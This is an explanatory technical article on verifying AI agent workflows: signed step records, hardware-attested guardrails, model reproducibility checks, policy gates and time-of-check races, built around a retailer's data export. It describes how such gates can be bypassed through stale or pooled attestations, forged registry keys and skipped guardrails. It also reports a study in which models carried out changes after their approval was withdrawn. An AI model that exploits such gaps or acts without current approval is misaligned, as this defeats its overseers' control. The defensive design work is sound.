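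The retailer should therefore have the privacy officer sign on a separate page or device that the agent cannot operate. The page should show the scanner's signed report and the contract record, not just the agent's summary of them.

Even then, a valid signature does not show that the officer opened scan.json, read it or understood it. A colleague might have signed from the officer's unlocked computer. The retailer could record how long the report was on the screen, but an officer can leave a report open for 40 seconds without reading it. Zhao points out that neither a confirmation nor a formal approval shows what a person understood. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and a list of approvals is not evidence that they can.

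Asking for more signatures can make things worse if people approve by habit. Zhao suggests letting one approval cover a defined batch, such as several named documents for one recipient. The privacy officer could then spend ten minutes on one list of files instead of a few seconds on each of 50 requests. To measure the officer's attention, the retailer would need a different kind of test, such as occasionally submitting a file that contains a known phone number and checking whether the officer refuses it.

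### Protected hardware: Proof-of-Guardrail

With the attestors described so far, the partner still has to trust the retailer's people or programs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces that dependence. It is a protected area of a computer in which the hardware keeps other software, including the operator's, from reading or changing a running program. When the program loads, the platform computes a digest of it, called a measurement. The platform can then sign a statement containing the measurement, a process called hardware attestation. Anyone who has the program's source code can work out what the measurement should be.

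*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to guardrails, which are filters that check an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies. In the paper's threat model, a developer offers an agent as an online service and advertises a public guardrail, but may skip it, change it or send a reply that never went through it. Users cannot inspect the service, and the developer does not want to reveal how the agent works. Users still have to trust the cloud provider, here Amazon, to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys.

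The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The platform measures the wrapper, including the guardrail, and only then does the wrapper load the private agent. For an instruction x and a response r, the wrapper computes

d = hash(x, r)

and asks the platform for a signed statement that contains both the measurement m and d. The user then makes three checks:

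1. The platform's signature on the statement is valid.
2. The measurement m matches the one computed from the public source code.
3. The digest d matches the instruction that the user sent and the response that came back.

Without d, the developer could run the guardrail on a harmless reply and attach the resulting proof to a different one. Jin and colleagues allow a version that hashes only r, which shows that the guardrail handled the response but not which question the response answered.

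The same method would catch the dishonest developer who replaces the retailer's scan with a function that always returns "clean". Replacing the function changes the measurement, so the gate would reject the attestation even if the developer ran the machine. Someone would still have to read the original scanner's code and decide whether to trust it.

#### Tampering, speed and cost

Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. To test it, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a random byte of the signed statement in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks caught every change, as one would expect with sound hashes and signatures. The trials therefore show that the software makes the comparisons correctly, but they did not cover attacks on the hardware or the wrapper.

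The protected area made everything slower. The table gives average times in milliseconds for two sets of test questions, one of toxic chat messages and one of factual questions.

| Task | Protected | Ordinary | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety filter | 547 | 421 | 29.7% |
| Reply to a chat message | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38.0% |
| Loki, a fact-checking tool | 20,408 | 15,964 | 27.8% |
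| Reply to a factual question | 2,408 | 1,930 | 24.8% |

Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce and about 5 to verify. The averages add up to about 3.5 seconds, instead of 2.5, for a chat reply with one safety check and an attestation. The extra second would hardly matter for an export that also waits for a privacy officer.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. Over a month of continuous use, that is roughly $140 instead of $8. Much of the difference comes from memory, because the protected area has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment. A retailer whose scanner already needed a large machine would see a smaller increase.

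#### A valid proof from a filter that misses half

Llama Guard's recall on unsafe content was 0.54, so out of 100 unsafe responses, it would stop about 54 and pass about 46. All 46 would carry a valid proof, because the guardrail ran on each of them. Its precision on unsafe content was 0.59, so about 41 of every 100 items it flagged were safe.

Users see only the responses that pass, so the relevant figure for them is the precision on safe content, 0.87. About 13 of every 100 items that Llama Guard judged safe were unsafe. The published figures imply that a little under a quarter of the test items were unsafe, and in a service with a smaller share of unsafe responses, fewer of the approved ones would be bad. Loki did better on its own task, catching 81% of the non-factual answers, but the other 19% would still pass with a proof.

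Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can study it and look for harmful content that it accepts. The private agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper and run its own commands inside the protected area. To prevent this, they suggest letting the developer load only prompts and other text that the machine cannot execute.

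In the tests, part of the guardrail also ran outside the protected area. The wrapper sent each text to Llama Guard through another company's service, so the measurement covered the code that made the request but not the model that answered it. The wrapper can confirm that it reached the genuine service, but the user still has to trust that service to run the right model. A scanner that runs entirely inside the protected area would avoid this gap.

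### Rerunning the step

The gate needs no witness for a step that someone else can repeat. If the anonymising program always gives the same output for the same input, a verifier can run it again on customers.csv and compare the result's digest with that of clean.csv. A match is stronger evidence than any signature on the original record. However, the verifier has to run the program a second time and see the original data, and the second requirement rules out the partner as verifier for A. Repeating the step also doesn't reveal flaws in the program, since any account numbers it overlooks the first time will be overlooked again.

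*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) extends this idea to steps that a language model performs. Each agent's certificate states how reproducible its output is. The verifier reruns the declared model with the recorded input and settings, and requires the new output to be identical or similar enough to the original. A dishonest agent could supply a false input that makes its output look right, so Zhou has the sender and the receiver both sign the input's digest, which works unless the sender is dishonest too.

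Identical output is often too much to ask, because hosted models can answer the same question differently even with randomness turned down as far as possible. Zhou measures similarity by comparing two texts character by character:

match = positions with the same character / length of the longer text

This measure penalizes small differences heavily. If the first run produces "no phone numbers found" (22 characters) and the second produces "no phone number found", only the first 15 characters match, because the missing "s" shifts the rest by one place. The score is 15/22, or 0.68.

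In tests of nine models, mostly from 2025, the average match between repeated runs of the same model ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Outputs from different models matched at 0.114 on average, so for Kimi it would be hard for the verifier to tell ordinary variation from a substituted model. Zhou proposes a threshold of 0.10 for prose, but the average for different models is above that, not well below it as Zhou writes, so an output from the wrong model with only average similarity would pass. A threshold of 0.146, which Zhou later derives from the data, works better, but the share of genuine outputs it rejects and the share of outputs from other models it accepts still add up to about 43 percentage points.

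Many tests together give a firmer answer about which model is running. If it passes n randomly chosen tests, then with 99% confidence it would fail at most this share of similar ones:

1 − 0.01^(1/n)

The limit is 37% after ten tests and 4.5% after 100. But the gate has to release or block one particular export. A substituted model that misbehaved on one file in a thousand would pass all 100 tests about nine times out of ten.

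Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier confirm a computation without repeating it or seeing the data. Zhou reports that proving one complete run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes. A faster proof takes 174 milliseconds for a text of 1,024 characters, but it shows only that two texts are similar, not that the declared model produced the second one. Basu adds that a model can run correctly and still give a false answer, and the proof would be valid.

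#### Chain verifiability depth

When several agents work in sequence, one that nobody can verify affects all those after it. Zhou expresses this as the chain verifiability depth. For a person who starts a chain of n agents, it is the position of the first agent without a reproducibility commitment:

depth = min { j ≥ 1 : agent j cannot be verified }

If there is no such agent, the depth is n.

Suppose a member of the retailer's staff starts four agents. Agent 1 extracts the customer table, agent 2 condenses the comments, agent 3 converts the file to the partner's format, and agent 4 adds totals. Agents 1, 3 and 4 give the same output every time, but agent 2 uses a model whose output varies too much to check, so the depth is 2. A verifier can rerun agent 3 and confirm that it converted its input correctly. But if agent 2 made up some comments, agents 3 and 4 would process the invented text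 correctly and pass their checks.

| Agent that cannot be verified | Depth | Outputs that a verifier can trace back to the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Agent 1 | 1 | None |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Agent 4 | 4 | 1, 2 and 3 |

A fully verifiable chain and one whose last agent is unverifiable both have a depth of 4, so an auditor who receives only the depth should also ask whether the last agent is verifiable.

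Zhou recommends putting models with variable output at the end of a chain. Where that is impossible, a checkpoint after the agent can restore the chain through human review, hardware attestation or a duplicate run. None of these is a simple fix for agent 2. A duplicate run is subject to the same variation in output that made the agent unverifiable. A reviewer would have to compare the condensed comments with the originals. Hardware attestation requires the model to run in a protected area, which Zhou says most current model services do not offer.

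The scan is less exposed to this problem because P examines the finished file. If the scanner is a conventional program, anyone with access to clean.csv can rerun it and get the same answer, no matter how many unverifiable agents handled the file beforehand. With agent 2 in the chain, the retailer could no longer show that the comments were genuine, but it could still show that the scanner found no phone numbers in them.

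## Checking the records before releasing an action

When the agent calls E, the retailer already has a signed workflow definition and a set of signed records. Before the upload starts, the gate must check whether those records satisfy the definition for this particular file and partner. in-toto's verifier makes much the same comparison for finished software, but it doesn't check who is making the request or whether someone has already used the approval.

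### The gate's procedure

For run 7731, the gate could take the following steps. It blocks the export if any step fails or hits an error, such as an unreachable database.

1. Check the signature on the request, and check that this caller may export customer data at all.
2. Load the workflow definition for exports and check the owner's signature, the version and the expiry date. If there is no definition, block.
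3. Read the records that came with the request. Check every signature, and check that every parent digest matches the record it refers to.
4. For each record, check that the key belongs to a performer whom the definition authorises for that step, and that nobody has revoked the key.
5. Check that every required step has a record, then follow the parent digests back from H. P and L must come before H, and A before P.
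6. Check the results. The scan must have found no personal data, the contract must cover this kind of data, and the officer must have approved the export, not refused it.
7. Compute the digest of the file in the request. It must equal the output of A, the input of P and the digest that the officer approved. The partner must be the one named in L and H.
8. Check that the records belong to this run, that none is older than the definition allows, and that the officer has not withdrawn the approval.
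9. Mark the approval as used, provided that nobody has used it before.
10. Release the file and record the decision.

The gate checks signatures early because it should not act on the contents of a record of unknown origin. Nennemann adds that checking them before the graph of parents prevents an attacker from keeping the verifier busy with a huge graph of unsigned tokens. Nennemann's draft also recommends giving up after 10,000 ancestors. Step 9 comes late because it is the only check that changes anything. If it came before step 7, a call with the wrong file would use up a valid approval.

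Step 9 is also the easiest to get wrong. If two copies of the agent request the same export at the same moment, two gate processes may both read "unused" and both release the file. The database has to test the entry and change it in one indivisible operation, for example:

`UPDATE approvals SET used = true WHERE id = 4471 AND used = false AND withdrawn = false`

The gate continues only if the command changed one row in the database, which can happen for only one of the two requests. The command also checks again, at the last possible moment, whether the approval has been withdrawn.

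### One valid export and five failures

In the valid run below, the steps took place in the order L, A, P, H, and clean.csv has the (invented) digest b40e.

| Run | What the agent submits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Four records for file b40e and partner R | Every step passes and the file goes out |
| Missing scan | Records for L, A and H only | Step 5 fails because P has no record |
| Wrong order | Four records, but the officer signed before the scan finished | Step 5 fails because H does not contain the digest of P's record |
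| Reused approval | The four valid records again, for a second export of the same file | Step 9 fails because the approval is already used |
| Changed data | The four valid records with a file whose digest is 77c2 | Step 7 fails because the officer approved b40e |
| Wrong signer | Four records, but the agent's key signed the one for P | Step 4 fails because only the scanning service may sign for P |

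Every signature in all five failed runs is genuine. A gate that stopped after step 3 would release all of them.

The retailer also has to decide how much the gate should tell an agent when it refuses an action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, separates refusals for missing evidence from refusals for evidence that is stale or belongs to something else. An agent can often supply missing evidence itself by running the scan, and the agents in Anand and colleagues' tests did better when the guard named the missing step. If the evidence is stale because the data has changed, the retailer needs a new scan and a new approval. Nennemann advises against detailed error messages, because an outsider could use them to find out which records exist. The retailer could reasonably give its own agents the full reason and tell everyone else only that the action was refused.

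### Authenticated Workflows and MAPL

Rajagopalan and Rao's *Authenticated Workflows* covers most of these steps in one system. It places an enforcement point in front of every tool, not only in front of the final action, and connects to nine agent frameworks through adapters of 200 to 500 lines each. Every call carries a policy identifier and a signature over both the arguments and that identifier:

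call = (arguments, policy, signature)

signature = Sign(K, arguments ‖ policy)

K is the caller's key. The enforcement point checks the call in three stages:

1. It verifies the signature with the caller's public key, which it gets from a central registry.
2. It retrieves the policy and confirms that it is the one the caller signed, so nobody can substitute a looser policy on the way.
3. It combines all the policies that apply and tests the call against the result.

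Administrators write the policies for the third stage in a language called MAPL. A policy P = (R, D, C) consists of the allowed tools and data R, the denied ones D, and conditions C, such as a limit on an argument or a required attestation. MAPL combines two policies by intersection:

R′ = R₁ ∩ R₂

D′ = D₁ ∪ D₂

C′ = the stricter of C₁ and C₂

For numeric limits, "stricter" means the smaller number, and for attestations it means everything that either policy requires. If the retailer's company policy requires H, the data team's policy requires P and the export tool's policy requires L, the combined policy requires all three. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can never add a permission, because R can only shrink, D can only grow, and the conditions can only accumulate. A sales team therefore cannot exempt itself from the scan by writing its own policy.

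However, a missing policy adds no conditions. If the policy store loses the data team's policy, the combined policy no longer requires P, and an export without a scan passes. Step 2 of the procedure above therefore blocks the export when it finds no definition.

The combined conditions are also a set without an order. A policy that requires P, L and H would accept a run in which the officer approved first. MAPL gets the order by giving each tool a policy that requires the attestation from the tool before it. Rajagopalan and Rao's example is a finance workflow with three steps:

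| Policy | Tool | Attestation it requires | Attestation the tool produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| fin:analyze | Analyse | user_authenticated | analysis_done |
| fin:report | Write report | analysis_done | report_done |
| fin:send | Email | report_done | – |

The email policy does not mention the analysis. It relies on the report tool to have refused any call that came before one.

In Rajagopalan and Rao's companion paper, *Protecting Context and Prompts*, each session keeps these attestations in an "authenticated context", a store that belongs to one user or agent and also contains its history and a sequence number. After each call, the software extends a hash chain with the caller's signature and the tool's result, and raises the number by one. A request includes the number that was current when the caller signed it. The enforcement point rejects the request if the number has changed since,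 so nobody can reuse an old request. But parallel calls conflict. If the agent signs requests for A and L at number 5, the first to finish raises the number to 6, and the agent has to sign the other again.

The companion paper also prints pseudocode for the enforcement point. It checks the caller's signature, combines the policies, tests the denied and allowed lists, and runs the tool. It does not test the conditions C, which include the required attestations, or compare sequence numbers. Rajagopalan and Rao describe both checks elsewhere in the paper, so the pseudocode is probably abridged. But a gate built exactly as printed would release an export without a scan.

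### Why checking one predecessor can enforce the whole order

The email tool checks for one attestation, yet the chain is supposed to guarantee two earlier steps. A proof by induction shows why this can work. Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the steps and aₖ the attestation for sₖ. Two assumptions are necessary:

- No step sₖ₊₁ runs unless aₖ exists.
- Nobody can produce aₖ before sₖ has finished.

The claim is that whenever sₖ runs, s₁ to sₖ₋₁ have already finished, in that order. It holds for k = 1 because no step comes before the first. Now suppose the claim is true for sₖ, and that sₖ₊₁ runs. The first assumption implies that aₖ exists, and the second implies that sₖ has finished. Since the claim is true for sₖ, it could only run after s₁ to sₖ₋₁ had finished in order. So s₁ to sₖ finished in order before sₖ₊₁ started, which is the claim for the next step.

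The same argument works for the retailer's partial order if H requires attestations for both P and L. This approach also makes policies easier to maintain. To add a legal review between the analysis and the report, the finance department writes one new policy and changes an existing one, and the email policy stays as it is.

The first assumption requires a check before every step. If the retailer's only gate is before E, and the approval page lets the officer sign without a scan, an attestation for H does not imply one for P. The retailer can add checks to the approval page and the scanner, or have the gate inspect the whole chain, as in the procedure above.

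### How a stale or unrelated attestation breaks the argument

Suppose the finance agent analyses the third-quarter accounts on Monday, then writes and sends the report. On Tuesday it receives the fourth-quarter accounts and calls the report tool without analysing them. If Monday's "analysis_done" is still in the context, the report tool runs and produces a new "report_done", and the email tool sends the report.

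Both assumptions of the proof hold here, and so does its conclusion that an analysis finished before the report. But that analysis covered different accounts, and the proof doesn't specify which accounts must be analyzed. Checking the age of the last attestation wouldn't help, because "report_done" is only minutes old. The stale attestation is one step earlier, and the email tool doesn't check it.

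To repair the argument, each attestation must include its run w and the digest dₖ of its output. The tool for the next step must then accept aₖ(w, dₖ) only if it is working in run w on an input with digest dₖ. The same induction then proves that every earlier step finished in this run, each working on the output of the one before. The MAPL policies in the finance example require only a name such as "analysis_done", with no run, digest or signer. The attestations that the companion paper's software generates also contain a call identifier and both parties' signatures, so a stricter policy could check these.

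Pieces of evidence can also each be current and still not belong together. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and gives an example with a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. Suppose a gate checks separately for a live approval and for any evidence that matches the current version. Approval 3 satisfies the first check and the version claim that came with approval 4 satisfies the second, although no live approval covers version 8.

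The faulty gate only requires some piece of evidence to satisfy each condition, so it can combine evidence from different justifications. Santos-Grueiro requires a single complete justification that satisfies every condition, with each claim labeled with the justification it belongs to. A computer-checked proof shows that the faulty gate can release an unauthorized action even if every issuer is honest. The problem has so far appeared only in examples that Santos-Grueiro constructed. In one, an adapter for LangChain, a widely used agent framework, rejected an approval pooled from different justifications, but accepted it once Santos-Grueiro removed the check that the claims belong together.

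At the retailer, pooling would combine an approval for one version of clean.csv with a scan of another. Step 7 prevents this by comparing A, P and H with the same digest.

### 174 tests without a failure

Rajagopalan and Rao tested *Authenticated Workflows* on 174 cases. They ran 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, such as prompt injection, stolen tokens and data exfiltration, on different combinations of frameworks. The system blocked every attack and no legitimate requests. It also blocked their re-creations of two publicised attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on GitHub's server for agent tools.

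This is good evidence that the software makes its comparisons correctly on these inputs across several frameworks, since a single failure would have revealed a bug. But with nearly ten cases per variant, many of the 174 probably exercise the same code. If the cases were independent random samples of attacks, the miss rate would be below 1.7% with 95% confidence. If only the 18 variants count as independent, that limit rises to about 15%. Neither figure applies to a real attacker, who looks for cases the designers left out instead of choosing at random. The published results also don't include the number of legitimate requests among the 174 cases, so it is hard to judge how meaningful the absence of false positives is.

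None of the 11 patterns skips or reorders a step, which is the failure the retailer worries about. Rajagopalan and Rao classify ten of the patterns as stopped by the written policies and one, an attack on session identifiers, as stopped by the cryptography. Most of the tests therefore show that suitable policies block the attacks they cover. For instance, the re-created Atlas attack used a hidden instruction to request credentials, and the policy denied access to credential files. In the companion paper, which reports 100% detection in six attack categories, they name policy writing ("garbage in, garbage out") as the biggest limitation.

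*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing required steps. The researchers generated artificial workflow plans and damaged some by removing an approval, using the wrong type of approval, or leaving one path to the action without an approval. Their validator accepted the sound plans and rejected plans with each kind of damage. The experiment only tested plans before they ran, and only for faults the researchers had thought of.

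### Trusting the gate's code and the control plane

Rajagopalan and Rao assume in their proofs that nobody can break the cryptography, that the enforcement code runs correctly, and that the control plane, which includes the key registry and the policy store, is trustworthy. The first assumption is reasonable for now.

By default, the enforcement code is a library inside the same process as the agent. The threat model allows an attacker to control the application's code but assumes that the attacker cannot bypass the framework or change the library's memory. That assumption can hold on a company server where nobody can modify the framework. It is much less plausible for a coding agent that can install packages and run shell commands under the same user account. Rajagopalan and Rao reply that a remote service checks each call again on its own side. This supports putting the retailer's gate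 in the upload service, on a separate machine that is the only one holding the partner's password.

They also prove that taking over one enforcement point does not weaken the others, because each makes its own decision. But all of them get their keys and policies from the same control plane. An administrator who can write to the registry could enter a new key under the scanner's name, and every enforcement point would then accept forged scans. An owner-signed workflow definition that lists the performers' keys, as in in-toto, prevents this. The gate would still depend on the registry for key revocations.

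### How long the checks take

On an ordinary eight-core machine, Rajagopalan and Rao measured about 89 microseconds to verify a signature and less than 15 to update a hash chain. With one of each per record, n records take at most about

n × (89 + 15) microseconds

Checking the retailer's four records takes 0.42 milliseconds, and checking 1,000 records takes 0.1 seconds. At that rate, Nennemann's limit of 10,000 ancestors would take about one second. Fetching and combining the policies typically adds less than half a millisecond.

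In the same measurements, a check by a language model took 150 to 500 milliseconds, roughly 360 to 1,200 times as long as checking four records. Verifying a chain would take as long as the fastest of these model checks only if the chain had more than 1,400 records. But a language model might notice that a file looks like a renamed customer list, which no signature check can do.

These timings leave out two larger delays. The gate has to hash the exported file itself, which can take a second or more for a file of several gigabytes. It also has to contact other services and record that it has used the approval. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with separate approval and ticket services, the complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and selecting a valid justification took less than 1 millisecond of that.

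### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose the gate computes the digest of clean.csv at 14:10:00 and the upload tool opens the file three seconds later. If another process replaces the file in between, the partner receives data that the gate never examined. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. For a file, the gate can prevent this by making a copy that the agent cannot change, then hashing and uploading that copy.

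A copy does not help if the officer withdraws the approval at 14:10:01. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists similar changes that can happen after a decision, such as expired evidence or a new version of the policy.

Agents lengthen the gap between a check and the action that relies on it, because the model takes time to run between calls. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks and judged that 56 contained a check whose result could become outdated before the agent relied on it. Combining the check and the action into one tool reduced the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds. The 56 tasks are possible problems that the researchers identified by hand, not successful attacks.

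In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how ten open-source browser agents handled changes to a page during a task, using nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one task, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that selected a button by its identifier often coped with a shifted layout, but not with a changed price. Checking the page again just before each action cut the time between check and action from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds, but the page could still change in that time.

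*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey from July, found only these two papers on the problem. Proposed defences have multiplied faster than measurements. By September, *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) listed seven recent designs that move checks closer to the action.

#### Approvals that changed during the task

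Santos-Grueiro's study is the closest to the retailer's problem because it measures approvals. It begins with 17 published security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as when someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

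In the main experiment, five models carried out tasks on local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the owner's approval and the facts it was based on still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change without a gate.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
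|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some of the requests.)

Without a signal, the models could have discovered the change with their reading tools in only 14 of the 36 runs, so the first column partly reflects missing information. Even in those 14 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol made eight unauthorised changes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made nine. A timely notice almost eliminated unauthorised changes for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only if the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12. A gate that checked authority at the moment of the change prevented all unauthorised changes, which is expected because the gate and the scoring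 use the same rule.

Even a good model cannot always prevent an action from running on outdated data. LangChain's approval feature shows the reviewer the data as they were when the model requested the action, waits for the decision, and then runs the action without checking the data again. When Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during that wait, all 28 affected writes went through, across 23 runs, and the model had no turn in which to stop them. An added check blocked all 28 writes.

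#### Making the check and the action inseparable

If one database holds both the approval and the data, a single transaction can check the approval and change the data. If separate services hold them, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, a permit for one exact action that works once and expires after a short time τ. The service that carries out the action uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the action. A reservation remains valid even if someone withdraws the approval after it was issued, so the action can still run for up to τ after the withdrawal, plus a margin for clock differences. Very short reservations fail more often. In a test with 16 parallel workers and separate targets, about 96% of the actions finished within 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300.

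The retailer's case is harder because no transaction can include the partner's server. The gate has to mark the approval as used before starting the upload. If the connection then fails, it may be unclear whether the partner received the file. Sending the file again could deliver it twice, while refusing could leave a legitimate export undelivered. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest repeating the request with an identifier derived from the approval record, so that the receiving server can detect the repeat. This works only if the partner's server supports such identifiers.

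*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane and Yerramsetti, 2026) reports a scripted replay of 42 cases in which 15 approvals lost their basis after being given. The software held back 14 of the actions, but the fifteenth had already taken effect, and the software could only compensate for it. The replay compared the system with one designed never to recheck, so it provides little evidence of how the design compares with other gates. The fifteenth case still matters to the retailer, which could refund a payment but could not take back customer data that a partner had already read.

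### Whether a record may count towards permission

Nennemann's draft states that Execution Context Tokens "do not convey authorization" and forbids software to treat a token, or any set of parent references, as a grant of permission. Bindschaedler and colleagues make a similar point under the heading "Logs are not commit predicates". A log entry that Alice approved something does not identify the file, the path of the run or the version of the policy that the approval covered. In MAPL, by contrast, the email tool rejects a call without "report_done" but may accept the same call with it, so whether the call is permitted seems to depend on the record.

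The best reply is that the policy grants the permission, and the record is only evidence that one of the policy's conditions holds. MAPL permits a call only if the tool is in R and not in D, and the call satisfies C. An attestation can help only with C, so an agent without the export tool in its R would fail even with a perfect chain. Nennemann's draft is also less strict than it first appears, since it tells the receiver not to process a request whose token fails verification. Under either design, a bad record can therefore block an action, but a good record is never enough to permit one.

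This reply is enough for A, P and L, but not for H, because the officer's approval is itself a decision to permit the export. The officer can later withdraw that permission, but the statement "the officer approved this file at 14:08" will still be true. A gate that treats the signed record as the permission would release the file even after the withdrawal, since every signature would still be valid. Step 8 therefore checks the current status of the approval as well as the record.

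The published designs differ on what should happen when the rules change after an approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the policy version when the transaction begins and check the approval against that version. Santos-Grueiro counts it as a failure when a product carries out a queued action after its owner has tightened the policy. The first approach makes a decision easier to reconstruct, and the second is safer for an export that nobody can undo.

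Even if the policy formally grants the permission, in practice anyone who can issue the one missing attestation can turn a refusal into a release. The retailer should therefore control who holds the scanner's and the officers' keys as carefully as it controls who may export customer data.

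## Keeping the chain valid across services, long waits and exceptions

So far, the retailer's gate has had all four records and the key needed to verify each signature, and the officer's approval has arrived soon after the scan. Now suppose a contractor anonymises and scans the files, the privacy officer takes six hours to answer, and the partner wants to check the chain before accepting the data. The export can still fail even though nobody has forged a record or skipped a step.

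### What breaks when work changes hands

The officer's approval refers to the scan record, which may exist only in the contractor's database. Under Nennemann's draft for Execution Context Tokens (signed step records that list their parents), software must reject a token if it cannot find the parents. Each token also names its intended readers. If the contractor addressed the scan token only to the retailer, the partner has to reject it, even if the signature is valid. So the contractor has to know when it runs the scan who may want to check the record later.

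The retailer may not know the contractor's key either. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, separates obtaining a key from establishing whose key it is. Software can look up the key in a public directory, but someone has to confirm that it belongs to this contractor, for instance by comparing its digest with one printed in the contract. After that, the contractor can sign each new key with the old one, so the retailer doesn't have to repeat the check.

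Services may also use different names for the same step. The contractor's record might list it as "pii_check", while the workflow definition requires "scan". For approvals, Reece wants the parties to declare such mappings in advance and to treat a missing or ambiguous one as a failed check. The same rule is sensible for scans, provided that someone compares the steps as well as their names, because a "pii_check" that reads only the column headings is not equivalent to the retailer's P.

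The history may also reveal more than the partner should see. Digests hide the file, but Nennemann's tokens still show which agents took part, what they did and when.

Even inside one system, an approval may not carry over when one agent hands work to another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a team of five agents that query US drug-label data, each of which needs a supervisor's approval. The policy ties each approval to one session of one agent. Every time one agent delegated a query to another, a new session began and the old approval no longer counted, which led to 40 blocked calls. Blocking calls is safer than letting unapproved ones through, but if a person has to give each new approval, that person will soon approve by habit.

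### Dapr 1.18

The open-source toolkit Dapr runs a helper program called a sidecar next to each application. The sidecar stores a workflow's history as a list of events and replays it after a crash, so the workflow can continue where it stopped. Version 1.18, announced on 10 June, added optional signing of this history (Dapr, 2026). Unlike most of the agent designs described above, this signing feature is part of released software.

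According to Dapr's *Workflow history signing*, the sidecar signs the new events after each step of the workflow:

d = hash(new events)

signature = Sign(K, hash(previous ‖ d))

Here "previous" is the digest of the previous signature entry, and K is the sidecar's private key. The sidecar prefixes each event with its length before hashing, so different lists of events cannot produce the same bytes. Dapr's certificate service, Sentry, gives each sidecar a certificate that names its application. The sidecar stores the events, the signature and any new certificate in one transaction.

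Whenever a sidecar loads the workflow, even to answer a status query, it checks the whole chain. The signatures must link up and cover every event, and the digests must match the stored bytes. Each certificate must come from a trusted root, belong to the application that owns the workflow, and have been valid at the time of the events. What happens after a failure depends on the cause:

| Cause | Dapr's response |
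|---|---|
| Someone altered a running workflow's history | Adds a final event marked DAPR_WORKFLOW_HISTORY_TAMPERED, stops the workflow and keeps the altered history for investigators |
| Someone altered a finished workflow's history | Returns an error to the reader and changes nothing |
| A host without signing loads a signed workflow, or the reverse | Reports a configuration error and changes nothing |

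Stopping is the right response for a payment, but it lets anyone who can write to the database halt a payment by changing one byte. The history also passes every check if an administrator restores a complete older version, as with any hash chain that has no outside copy. The sidecar could then resume from the earlier point and repeat a payment it had already made.

#### The wire transfer

CNCF gives the example of a bank whose wire-transfer system accepts requests only from approved payment workflows, so that nobody can skip the fraud check, the approval and the compliance review by calling the transfer system directly. With Dapr's features, a $40,000 payment to a supplier might go like this:

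1. A workflow in the payments application runs the fraud check and the compliance review, then waits for an approval.
2. It calls a child workflow in the wire application and asks Dapr to send its history along. Dapr does this only if the call requests it.
3. The payments sidecar signs the events it sends and attaches its certificates.
4. The wire sidecar checks that the certificates lead to a trusted root, that they name the payments application, and that the signature covers all the events without gaps.
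5. The wire workflow's own code looks up the three steps, checks their results, and compares the payee and amount with the request.
6. After the transfer, the wire sidecar signs an attestation of the outcome for the payments workflow.

The attestation in step 6 names the calling workflow and the exact call, and includes a digest of the input and output. The payments sidecar compares these with its own signed history, so nobody can present "transfer completed" from another payment as the result of this one.

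The bank has to write step 5 itself, because Dapr has no list of required steps. This is easy to get wrong. In the sample code from Dapr's *Workflow history propagation*, the Python version approves an order if an earlier merchant check "completed", without reading the result. The C# version looks only for the parent workflow's name, not for the merchant check. A bank that copied these teaching examples would pay out after a failed fraud check.

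The forwarded history is also a snapshot from the moment of the call. If the approver withdraws approval a minute later, the history will not show it, so the wire application has to check the approval's current status.

The approval also needs extra care because it reaches the workflow as an external event, which the payments sidecar signs into the history with its own key, not the approver's. Dapr discards a result for an activity or child workflow that nobody scheduled, but it doesn't check external events this way. The bank should therefore have the approver sign the event and have the workflow verify that signature.

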